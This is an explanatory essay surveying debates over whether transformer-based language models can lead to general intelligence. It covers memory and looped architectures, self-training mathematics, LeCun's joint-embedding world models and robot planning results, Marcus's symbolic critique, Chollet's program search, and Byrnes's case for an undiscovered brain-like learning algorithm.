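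Their largest model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. Its predictions kept improving with longer texts as much as those of a transformer with full attention, which was not true of two recurrent models, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet. At 128,000 tokens it also ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But full attention was far better at finding one exact detail in a long text. Compression would be expected to lose such details, which is a reason to combine this kind of memory with attention.

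All of these systems show that a network can usefully change its own weights while it runs, but they don't yet amount to continual learning in Patel's sense. In the standard tests the memory resets for each new text, so the models have a better way to handle a long document but carry nothing over from one job to the next. A developer could save the memory and reload it, but would then have to show that it still worked after a year of updates, and forgetting would become a problem again.

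Commercial interest in alternatives to the transformer exceeds what this evidence supports. Zuzanna Stamirowska is chief executive of Pathway, a company that builds such alternatives. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), she argues that transformers are naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience. She may be right, but she is selling an alternative. Pathway's model, BDH, is also small. It has 150 million weights, and Google's open model Gemma 4 is well over a hundred times that size.

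### Models that loop through their layers

Anil's main complaint is that transformers have limited depth. A transformer usually has no more than about a hundred layers, and it can do further computation only by writing a chain of thought. He regards this as a workaround, because the model has to compress its intermediate work into words and generate them one at a time, which takes more computation as questions get harder.

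A looped model runs some of its layers repeatedly before predicting each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion weights in 2025 and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers convert the text into an internal state, a core of four layers processes that state repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. The core receives the original input on every pass, which helps keep the state tied to that input. The number of passes varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so the core learned to improve the state whatever the number of passes. After training, more passes improved the answers, but scores on easy tests levelled off after fewer passes than scores on school arithmetic.

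Ouro, a later project led by Rui-Jie Zhu (2025), trained looped models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens. The models normally make four passes through all their layers, and they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much calculation per token as one pass through 10 billion, so looping mostly saves memory. The comparison models were also trained on different data. To find the source of the gain, Zhu and colleagues ran smaller controlled experiments, in which looped and ordinary models stored about the same number of facts per weight, but looping helped models combine facts.

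Looping helps with reasoning, which is on Hassabis's list, but not with lasting memory. The same is true of the Continuous Thought Machine, another design that *The Post-Transformer Era* covers. This design represents information in the timing of its units' activity and can run for longer on difficult inputs. A system could combine a looped core with an updating memory, which may be what "one or two" breakthroughs would look like.

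### Training a model on its own output

Models might gain lasting learning without a new architecture if developers trained them on the enormous amount of text they already produce as they work. In a February 2026 interview, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who expects AGI to come from a more brain-like kind of learning, doubted that LLMs could build new knowledge on new knowledge indefinitely. The discussion that followed covered the mathematics of self-training.

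Byrnes first said that training a model on the very tokens it had produced would make it collapse into its favourite answers. A reader pointed out that this isn't so in the simplest case. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives to a text $x$. If it generates a very large number of texts in proportion to those probabilities and trains on all of them together, the average push on its weights is

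$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\nabla\log p(x)\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)}=\nabla\sum_x p(x)=\nabla 1=0$$

A model trained to predict its own output learns nothing on average, because it is already the best possible predictor of that output. Its probabilities always add up to one, so the training updates cancel. With a small sample they don't cancel exactly, and over many rounds rare kinds of text can disappear by chance.

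Byrnes agreed, and replied that his claim holds at lower temperatures. Temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature $T$ the software draws from probabilities proportional to $p(x)^{1/T}$, so $T=1$ leaves them unchanged and lower values favour the most likely option. If a model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, sampling at $T=0.5$ produces A 69% of the time. Training on those samples raises the model's own probability for A to 69%. A second round raises it to 84% and a third to 96%, though the model has received no evidence for A. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

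Now suppose that B is correct and that the answers can be checked. If the developer discards every A and trains only on the Bs, the model becomes more likely to answer B, even though it was originally more likely to answer A. The check supplies the information about which answer is correct. This is essentially why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve a model beyond its first guesses.

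### Whether a line of models could accumulate knowledge

Another reader used this to question whether continual learning is necessary. Each generation of people learns what it can and gives the next a better start, so no one has to rediscover mathematics in one lifetime. If a million copies of a future Claude Opus 9 each gathered a week of experience, and Anthropic trained Opus 10 on the results a month later, knowledge would accumulate from one model to the next even though no single model learned continually.

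Byrnes thought this was equivalent to Opus 9 fine-tuning itself, and he expected it to fail over time. To gain anything, the model would have to think for a while, produce finished work, and train on that work without the thinking that led to it. He allowed that this might help a little. But some of the work would be wrong, training would store the mistakes in the weights, and the next round would build on them with more confidence. He argued that people invented mathematics without proof assistants to check them or new training data from outside. He doubted that millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world would do the same, even in thousands of years.

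The reply was that this describes training on unfiltered output, which no sensible developer would do. Agents that do real intellectual work can run experiments and ask people to review the results. Developers could then train the next model on the agents' equivalent of papers and textbooks rather than on their raw notes.

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Say a generation of models passes on $B$ false beliefs. The next one catches a share $c$ of them, but each surviving or forgotten error also leads it into $g$ new ones on average, and it makes $m$ fresh mistakes of its own:

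$$B_{\text{next}}=(1-c+g)\,B+m$$

If $c$ is larger than $g$, errors level off at $m/(c-g)$ and true discoveries can accumulate alongside them. If $g$ is larger, errors multiply. Byrnes in effect expects $g$ to exceed $c$ once models go beyond what human data covers, while his critics expect experiments and review to keep $c$ larger.

Both could be right in different fields. In mathematics, a proof checker catches nearly every false step, and models have begun to resolve open problems. In business strategy or political theory, a mistake can survive for decades, among people too. Human science also had long periods of confident error, and it recovered because experiments and rivals kept correcting it. This suggests that the sealed box is an unfair test if it leaves out any world worth experimenting on. Byrnes did include a virtual environment in his version, so this objection depends on how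 rich that environment is. Sutton would side with Byrnes about simulations. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator, and he thinks an agent has to keep correcting its approximations against the real world.

Even a successful line of models would only partly answer Patel's complaint. A month is a long time to wait for an assistant to stop repeating a mistake, and many firms would refuse to let their private work be used to train a model that their competitors can also use. That might not matter much for AGI in OpenAI's economic sense, since a laboratory could retrain often and cover most economically valuable work. By Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, faster retraining would not fix the basic weakness.

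## The view that language models are the wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that any additions would turn a language model into a general intelligence. He thinks LLMs learn from the wrong material and have the wrong objective. He set out an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He left Meta in late 2025 to build it at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

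According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the 2022 proposal has six modules, and LeCun assumes that gradient descent can train through all of them. The central module is a world model, and others perceive the current situation, propose actions and score the outcomes that the world model predicts. So LeCun keeps most of deep learning but wants to stop using text generation as the core of the system.

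### What text leaves out

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has calculated in several talks that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes of visual data, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly two megabytes a second. Thirty trillion tokens of text, at three bytes each, come to about the same amount, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read them. A chart in LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, shows babies acquiring object permanence and a grasp of gravity in their first 14 months, when language can't have taught them much.

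Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since most of a video frame repeats the one before it. LeCun considers this redundancy useful, because a learner can find regularities only in data that contains them. But the quantity of visual data can't fully explain the difference between children and AI models, so children must also learn more from each hour. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's ideas, trained on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and a robot using it still often failed to pick up a cup.

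LeCun's favourite example is driving. In Seoul in October, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere or a robot that does a task without training for it (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Teenagers bring more than sixteen years of experience to their first lesson, which supports LeCun's argument because he thinks those years built the world model that lets them learn so quickly.

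### Predicting every detail

LeCun accepts that predicting the next token works well for code and mathematics. He thinks it works there because the sequences are fairly predictable, unlike most information about the physical world. A language model can also give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are too many possible next seconds of a video to list.

One way around this is to train a network to predict the pixels directly, but its predictions are often blurry. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a certain pixel will be white (1) if it goes left and black (0) if it goes right. The guess $x$ that minimises the expected squared error, $\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12x^2$, is 0.5, so the network predicts a grey ball on both sides. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future at a time, but they still use much of their capacity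 on details that rarely affect what an agent should do, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, isn't convinced that such heavy compression is better. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes how Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then practised inside its own predictions until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce pixels, but Hafner says it makes its predictions in an abstract space. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and is about whether the abstract description should also have to contain enough detail to redraw the scene.

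### Planning without an explicit world model

LeCun has also said that he can't imagine a true agent that is unable to foresee the consequences of its actions. An LLM has no separate component that tries out actions and compares the results. It can do something similar in a chain of thought by describing several options and their consequences, but the quality of those descriptions depends on what the network has learned about the world.

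Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, who debated LeCun on this, thinks language models may have learned a lot. According to The Decoder, he compared their training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produced great complexity. He also pointed to studies of their internal workings that found pathways for doing mathematics that nobody had programmed.

A 2024 experiment that 蒋 describes provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. It gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to take a detour, as if it had no coherent map of the streets. This shows that a model can predict well without having learned the structure behind its data, though a much larger model with more varied training might not have the same fault.

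### Whether errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is mathematical. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and errors are independent, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. In his original thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun wrote that training can lower the error rate but cannot eliminate the problem. He concluded that LLMs would have to stop being autoregressive, that is, stop generating each token from the ones before it.

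Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether real systems make errors that are independent and impossible to recover from. According to PPC Land, LeCun's slide openly states the independence assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

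Suppose first that a model's errors cluster. One in ten of its 1,000-token answers is based on a misreading of the question, and 10% of the tokens in that answer are wrong. The other nine answers contain no errors. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are entirely correct.

Now suppose that errors occur at random but the model can notice and repair them. At each token, a model on the right track leaves it with probability $e=0.01$, and a model that has gone wrong gets back with probability $r=0.1$. In a long answer, the chance of being on the right track at the end settles at

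$$\frac{r}{r+e}=\frac{0.1}{0.11}\approx 91\%$$

and doesn't fall further however long the answer becomes. Reasoning models do something like this when they check a step and start again, and a program that tests their code or proofs makes errors easier to catch. The formula is therefore a poor argument against LLMs in general. It applies better to an agent whose mistakes can't be undone, for instance one that has deleted the only copy of a file.

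Errors also accumulate in the kind of system LeCun prefers. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a limitation of its model, which feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. To correct for this, the system carries out one action, observes the result and plans again. An LLM agent corrects itself in much the same way when it reads an error message and revises its program.

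### How joint-embedding prediction works

LeCun calls his alternative a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or encoding, is a vector that represents an input. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give an unusually simple version, which LeCun co-wrote. An encoder turns each video frame $o_t$ into a vector $z_t$. A predictor takes that vector and the action $a_t$, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the encoding of the next frame:

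$$z_t=\text{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\text{pred}(z_t,a_t)$$

Training minimises the distance between the predicted encoding of the next frame and its actual encoding. The network never has to reconstruct the frame itself, so the encoder can discard details the network can't predict.

Unfortunately the encoder can also drop everything. If it gives every frame the same vector, the predictor is always right and has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it has been one of the main difficulties of the approach. Maes and colleagues add a second term to the error:

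$$L=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,R(Z)$$

$R(Z)$ projects the encodings of many frames onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. If all the encodings were identical, the values along each direction would be too, and the penalty would be large. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. V-JEPA 2 instead prevents collapse by taking its targets from a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

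After training, the system plans by search. It encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal, then draws several hundred random sequences of actions. For each sequence, the predictor computes the resulting encoding, and the program measures its distance from the goal's encoding. The program keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats this several times before the robot makes its first move. With 800 samples and ten rounds, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose one action on a single graphics card. A comparable planner that used a video generator took four minutes.

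Even an encoding that hasn't collapsed may leave out what matters. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI Labs and several universities, describes a model trained on robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects changed between clips. The background was easier to predict than the robot, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot, and planning failed completely. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer, from two successive encodings, the action taken between them. This result points to a weakness in LeCun's argument, because the parts of a scene that are easiest to predict can be useless for acting in it. Randall Balestriero, who works with LeCun on these models, has said that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful.

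LeCun's systems often use the same architecture as LLMs, in the strict sense of the word. The encoder and predictor in both V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, for example, are transformers. His objection to LLMs is therefore mostly about the training objective and how a system chooses its actions.

### Robots that plan with a world model

Meta trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on internet video, then trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. It moved the arm to a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, while Octo, an earlier model trained to imitate demonstrations, did so in 15% and 10%. These are good results for so little robot data, but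 each rate is based on only 20 trials, and the researchers tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also gave the system two intermediate images, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination.

Without those intermediate images, the planner failed at every attempt. The arm has to reach for a cup before moving it, and reaching may make the camera image look less like the goal. When that happens, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead won't select that movement. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and university researchers, reports a solution that adds a second world model, which predicts in longer steps and generates intermediate goals for the original model. With about 130 hours of robot data and a single goal image, the system placed the cup in 70% of trials and the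 box in 60%. *PILOT* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another arm, where adding intermediate goals raised success from zero to 55%.

Meta has also tried making the models bigger. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, much as it does for language models, and a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the larger models' error well. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ FLOP. On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials and lifted them in 50%, but completed pick-and-place in only 27%. The much smaller hierarchical system did better at pick-and-place. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the method of planning may matter as much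 as size.

Zholus and colleagues also tested two vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output movements. π0.5, the better of the two at pick-and-place, succeeded in 53% of those trials but never lifted an object when told to. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its robot data. They warn against comparing the two kinds of system directly, because one received an instruction and the other a picture. The two kinds are also becoming more alike. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) changed how a JEPA planner scores possible actions. On a real arm, the changed planner completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal image and 94 when given typed instructions. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes work that feeds JEPA encodings into vision-language-action models.

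AMI Labs has shown less so far. In *H-JEPA*, three levels of prediction raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, but Zhang and colleagues used only recorded video for the real-robot part and left testing on a physical robot for later. All of this work is still small compared with language models. RoboJEPA's largest training run used about a sixth of the compute of the 70-billion-weight language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. RoboJEPA's modest success rates are therefore weak evidence against the approach, but nobody has shown that the approach leads to anything like general intelligence.

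### Marcus and explicit symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different complaint, which would apply to LeCun's systems as well. He argues that neural networks lack rules that apply to any value of a variable. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 0011, a person copies it. The network answers 0010, because the part of it that produces the last digit has only ever learned to produce 0. A rule such as "output $x$, whatever $x$ is" would cover the new case immediately. (A transformer uses the same weights at every position, which helps with this particular failure.)

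Marcus would keep neural networks for perception and other pattern recognition, and combine them with a symbolic part that stores facts and applies rules exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) worked roughly like this. A language model suggested new lines and points for a geometry problem, and a conventional program deduced what followed from them.

In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees systematicity. Philosophers use this term for the fact that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. As evidence, Eponon and colleagues cite models that solved competition mathematics problems but failed when researchers chained two school problems together. They regard chain of thought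 as a workaround that doesn't address the cause.

Their paper also contains a good objection to Marcus. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that produces "John loves Mary" but can't produce "Mary loves John". Someone has to choose the right rules, or the system has to learn them. And if a patch works reliably enough, it is hard to see why the lack of a guarantee should prevent AGI, since people make plenty of errors of this kind too.

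Current products already contain some of what Marcus asks for. When an LLM writes a program and runs it, the computer executes the program's rules exactly. In an item in French Tech Journal, both Marcus and LeCun say their criticism concerned a "pure LLM". If a model with a code interpreter doesn't count as pure, Marcus's view is close to that of people who think LLMs need a few additions, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how central the symbolic part should be.

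### Chollet and program search

François Chollet, who judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, thinks gradient descent is badly suited to learning from two or three examples. Gradient descent adjusts a smooth function a little at a time and usually needs a lot of data to determine the function's shape. He would instead have the system search for a short program that explains the examples.

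A puzzle might show three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unknown change turns the first grid of each pair into the second. If the system has 100 basic operations, such as "find the largest shape" or "reflect", there are $100^5$, or 10 billion, five-step programs. A computer can run each one on the three examples and discard it as soon as it gives a wrong answer. A program that passes will probably work on a fourth grid, because few short programs fit all three examples by accident.

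The number of candidate programs grows far too quickly for search alone to solve harder problems, so Chollet would use deep learning to guide it. Given a puzzle, a trained network would predict which operations are worth trying. If it narrowed the choice to five at each step, only 3,125 five-step programs would remain. The system would also save useful pieces of successful programs so that it could solve later problems in fewer steps. In 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

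The method needs a suitable set of basic operations and a clear test of success, so it is promising for puzzles, code and parts of science. But running a program on three examples can't show whether a business plan is sound. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same limitation. The two approaches are also becoming hard to tell apart. In December 2024, Chollet himself described OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as apparently searching over programs written in ordinary language, and coding agents now routinely write, run and revise real code.

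### Language models in the physical world

If LeCun is right that language models understand the physical world poorly, systems based on them should be bad at controlling robots. They now do better than his argument would suggest. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics series began in 2025 as a version of Gemini trained to output movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company reports a trial in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

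The trial is good evidence that this kind of model can do useful physical work. It is much weaker evidence about adaptation, because a production line is a controlled place where the same parts keep arriving, and the success rate doesn't measure how much practice the robot needed. LeCun's teenager is impressive for learning in a few hours, so a robot that needed months of data to reach 96% would be consistent with his argument.

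*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides more direct evidence about new tasks. It gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A model built mainly for text and code can therefore control a body at all, which counts against the strong claim that such training produces no usable knowledge of physics. LeCun could fairly reply that today's models also learn from images, so they no longer depend on text alone. But then his point about text is a reason to change the training data, which developers can do without giving up the transformer or next-token prediction.

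The 39 failures matter too, especially because they happened in a simulator, where friction, worn parts and bad lighting cause less trouble than in a real kitchen. The score also doesn't measure whether a model would improve after an hour of practice at a task it had failed, and keep the improvement the next day.

LeCun's own system can't yet be compared directly with language models. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, AMI Labs had released no model or benchmark results as of mid-November 2026, and its leaders didn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Meanwhile, language models keep improving on physical tasks. FutureSearch cites a score of 87% for Gemini 4 Argon on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, and 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a robot simulation called RoboDojo. FutureSearch gives AMI Labs a 15% chance of publicly beating the leading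 LLM-based systems on a recognised test before 2028. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and LLMs complementary, a much milder position than LeCun's.

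## The view that the key learning algorithm is still undiscovered

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet would each build AGI largely out of existing methods, but Steven Byrnes thinks the most important part exists only in brains. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that LLMs will never become superhuman across the board, whatever developers add to them. He expects someone to find a different learning algorithm that is far more powerful and needs far less compute. He studies how to make a system that uses it safe, and hopes nobody finds the algorithm soon.

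By his standard, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this without any outside intelligence assigning them the next task. He thought the AI systems of 2025 were nowhere near that standard.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He infers that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, starting from random connections and learning from experience.

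His second argument for this is the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each one, so it has to encode a way of growing and learning instead.

People used the same brain design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah. Nobody trained the first scientists on examples of science. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so Byrnes doubts that human abilities depend on a long list of special-purpose parts.

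Yet nobody can reproduce the cortex. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. With a complete and correct theory, programmers could build something that sees, talks and does research. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", is still undiscovered.

This is a good argument that machines could learn as people do and that current theories of the cortex are missing something, but a much weaker argument that the missing part is simple. The basic code for training a transformer takes up far less than a megabyte, so 750 megabytes leaves room for a very intricate learning rule. The argument also doesn't show that the brain's method is the only one that works.

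Like Patel, Byrnes thinks a system with human-like learning wouldn't need training material made for each job. A person can learn to run a restaurant without studying emails and files from successful restaurants or practising in a simulated one. One critic replied that it hardly matters how an AI acquires the skill if the whole process is automatic. Byrnes answered that collecting the data is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist.

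### How much compute, research and time

Byrnes attaches numbers to his theory, but he supports some of them much better than others. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AGI at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He also expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so that would be at most $2\times10^{22}$. In practice he imagines researchers using ten or so H100s, a common data-centre chip, for perhaps two weeks. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, which gives

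$$10\times10^{15}\times(1.2\times10^{6}\text{ seconds})\approx1.2\times10^{22}\text{ FLOP}$$

The figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they may still be wrong. Byrnes says they rest largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. A reader roughly estimated the computation in a human lifetime at $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which is at least 15 times Byrnes's figure but still under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

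He argues at more length for his estimate that it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The estimate excludes the long search before those first results. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, involves millions of person-years of research over the same range of abilities.

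Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like system couldn't reach human level by imitating people. It would have to build up its abilities itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He thinks whatever might stop such a system from becoming superhuman would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it worked, developers could make it larger and faster or run many copies, and could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers for any details they had missed. He challenges critics to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of research.

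A long reply published with the essay proposes one. The first working version might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain, and closing that gap would take years of ordinary research. Developers would also combine the new algorithm with imitation, or with LLMs, because that would make early versions useful sooner. The reply adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, though getting from that core to today's models took many years of work. Byrnes has since argued that much of this work dealt with LLMs' need for data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. His reasons make it plausible that the last stretch would take less research than LLMs did, but they fall far short of supporting a specific limit of 30 person-years.

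He admits he is guessing when he puts the new paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025. For the early end, he notes that it took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4. The late end reflects how long a hard problem can take to solve. One reader objected that LLMs are the main reason anyone expects AGI soon, so if they fall short, there is no reason to expect a replacement within a decade, given that neuroscience is already an old field. Another answered that a human lifetime's worth of computation cost only about $200,000 in 2025 and was getting cheaper, so many more groups could afford to experiment. The second reader thought such reasons alone shouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

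### The ceiling on imitation

Byrnes doubts that learning from people's writing teaches LLMs how people discover things, because he thinks LLMs get almost all their power from imitation. Imitation very quickly gives a model much of what people know. But in *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that its natural ceiling is existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to get far beyond that.

He contrasts pretraining with how children learn. A child who doesn't understand a remark will usually ask about it, whereas pretraining teaches a network to produce the remark in the same context. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language that no one had taught them, but an LLM trained on text without any grammar would not start to produce grammatical sentences.

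A reader brought up a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which small networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world developed signals with consistent meanings. Byrnes replied that those networks had nothing to do with LLMs, since they didn't learn by imitation. That is fair, but it weakens his case somewhat, because they were ordinary networks trained by gradient descent. At least a little of this inventiveness seems to need a different objective rather than an undiscovered algorithm.

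Byrnes gave a more exact version of the argument in 2026. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million steps. Someone trains a transformer to predict the program's moves from beginner to expert, then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may well be able to play like a beginner or like an expert. To keep improving as the program did, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only what is in its context window. Byrnes accepts that transformers can imitate a few steps of learning in this way, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. He doesn't think they can imitate years of learning, just as no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into an expert with 20 years of experience.

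Byrnes's argument applies only to models with fixed weights. He says any lasting growth would come from an added training procedure, not from imitation. He has doubts about self-training, but he doesn't claim here that continual learning is impossible for LLMs.

### Whether verifiable rewards get past the ceiling

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can strengthen a solution that no person has written down. Byrnes agrees that this training makes a huge practical difference, but in summer 2026 he still thought imitation accounted for most of what LLMs can do.

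He offered a made-up example. Suppose that a network with random weights would solve a certain problem once in $10^{100}$ attempts. After pretraining it succeeds once in a thousand, and after reinforcement learning nine times in ten. If every doubling of the success rate counts as one bit, the two stages contribute

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}}\approx322\text{ bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}}\approx10\text{ bits}$$

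Yang Yue and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in 2025. When a model could solve a problem after reinforcement learning, the original model could generally solve it too, given enough attempts, sometimes as many as a thousand. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported tasks the same year on which the original model failed no matter how often it tried. Byrnes suspects that those tasks were simply long. If a solution takes 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step before training. Both experiments used open models that are now well behind the best.

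However, the number of bits a network uses to store something doesn't measure how useful it is for research. A network may use many bits to store facts about small towns and very few to store the habit of checking its work, though the habit helps research more. Combining familiar steps reliably can also make a hopeless task routine, and much human research is done this way.

Two recent results in mathematics refute the ceiling in its literal form, because neither was available for a model to copy. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that a ChatGPT model, prompted by a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, proved a conjecture by a method no human had thought of. An article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives a less dramatic account of the other result, on how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit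 apart. The model assumed that the mathematician Paul Erdős had guessed wrong and persisted with known approaches until it found a counterexample.

Byrnes now describes the limit as how much new knowledge a system can build. Over about 200 years, mathematicians developed number theory into a huge structure of concepts that depend on earlier ones. He accepts that reinforcement learning can do something comparable in principle, because AlphaZero overtook centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within days, but he sees no sign that it does so in LLMs. When mathematicians study an AI-generated result, he says, they can usually understand it with concepts they already have or can find in a textbook. This claim is more defensible than the original, but testing it would take years of observation.

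### Objections to a simple core

Several other architectures, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer without clearly beating it. One of Byrnes's critics took this to mean that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, which would leave little for a better algorithm to add. The same critic cited Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who believes that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another reader replied that the shared bottleneck could be the overall approach. The reply seems right on this point, because these networks all learn to predict text by gradient descent, so their similar results are weak evidence about a system that learns in some other way.

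A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, had a different doubt. This reader thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a large predictive model of the world, and that LLMs lack anything like the regions below the cortex, which help select actions and supply motivation. AGI might then be an LLM with some extra parts. Byrnes notes that the cortex works together with those regions, and much of his research concerns the reward signals behind human social instincts, but he places the decisive learning ability in the cortex. If he has the location wrong, the brain is better evidence for the view that LLMs need a few additions.

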